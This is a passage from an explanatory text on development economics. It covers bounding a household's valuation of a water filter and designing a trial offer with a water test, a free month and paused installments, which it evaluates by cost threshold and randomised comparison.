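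Bounds are useful even when they are wide. Suppose researchers in the filter experiment know only that the filter's looks add between 0 and 1 to the log odds of buying. A working filter is then worth between 25 and 50 dollars to a household with a loan. That range is precise enough for a charity that can supply a filter for 10 dollars, but a charity that would have to spend 35 dollars needs further research.

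### What to offer the household that said no

The household that refused the 10-dollar filter could be any of the original five: low-value, cash-short, doubting, exposed or unaware. A shopping assistant or a charity still has to act without knowing which.

The first step is to ask the household whether it has heard of the filter, how many beans out of ten it would use to show how likely the filter is to work, and whether it could find 10 dollars without going short next week. Each question is worth asking only if some answer to it would change the offer.

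Here one offer suits all five households, so it makes sense to start with it. The seller brings a filter, tests the household's water before and after filtering, and leaves the filter for a free month. The household then returns it or keeps it for 10 dollars, paid in small installments that pause during a bad month. The visit tells the unaware household that filters exist. The water test gives the doubting household a reason to change its mind, which the free month alone might not, because the filtered water looks the same. The installments help the cash-short household, and the pause protects the exposed one. The low-value household returns the filter and owes nothing.

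Suppose the visit and the month's use cost 3 dollars. If the household values a working filter at 50 dollars and supplying one costs 10, the gain is 40 dollars before the cost of the trial. The offer is then worth making if there is more than a 7.5% chance that the explanation is something other than low value. The seller also has to budget for people who don't pay in full, like some of the Nairobi stove buyers.

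The household should see the full list of payments before it decides, because the Nairobi borrowers found the loan less attractive once they saw theirs. It should also have to say yes to keeping the filter at the end of the month. If it keeps the filter only because nobody came to collect it, we learn very little about whether it wants one.

If the household returns the filter, the seller should accept that and stop offering it unless something changes. This refusal is much stronger evidence of what the household wants than the first one, and the seller should record that the household turned down a filter it had used for a month, with time to pay. If the household keeps the filter, the seller has done some good but hasn't learned which obstacle mattered. A charity that plans to reach thousands of households will want to know, because it may be paying for parts of the offer that few people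 need. It can leave out the water test for some randomly chosen households and the installments for others, and compare how many in each group return the filter.
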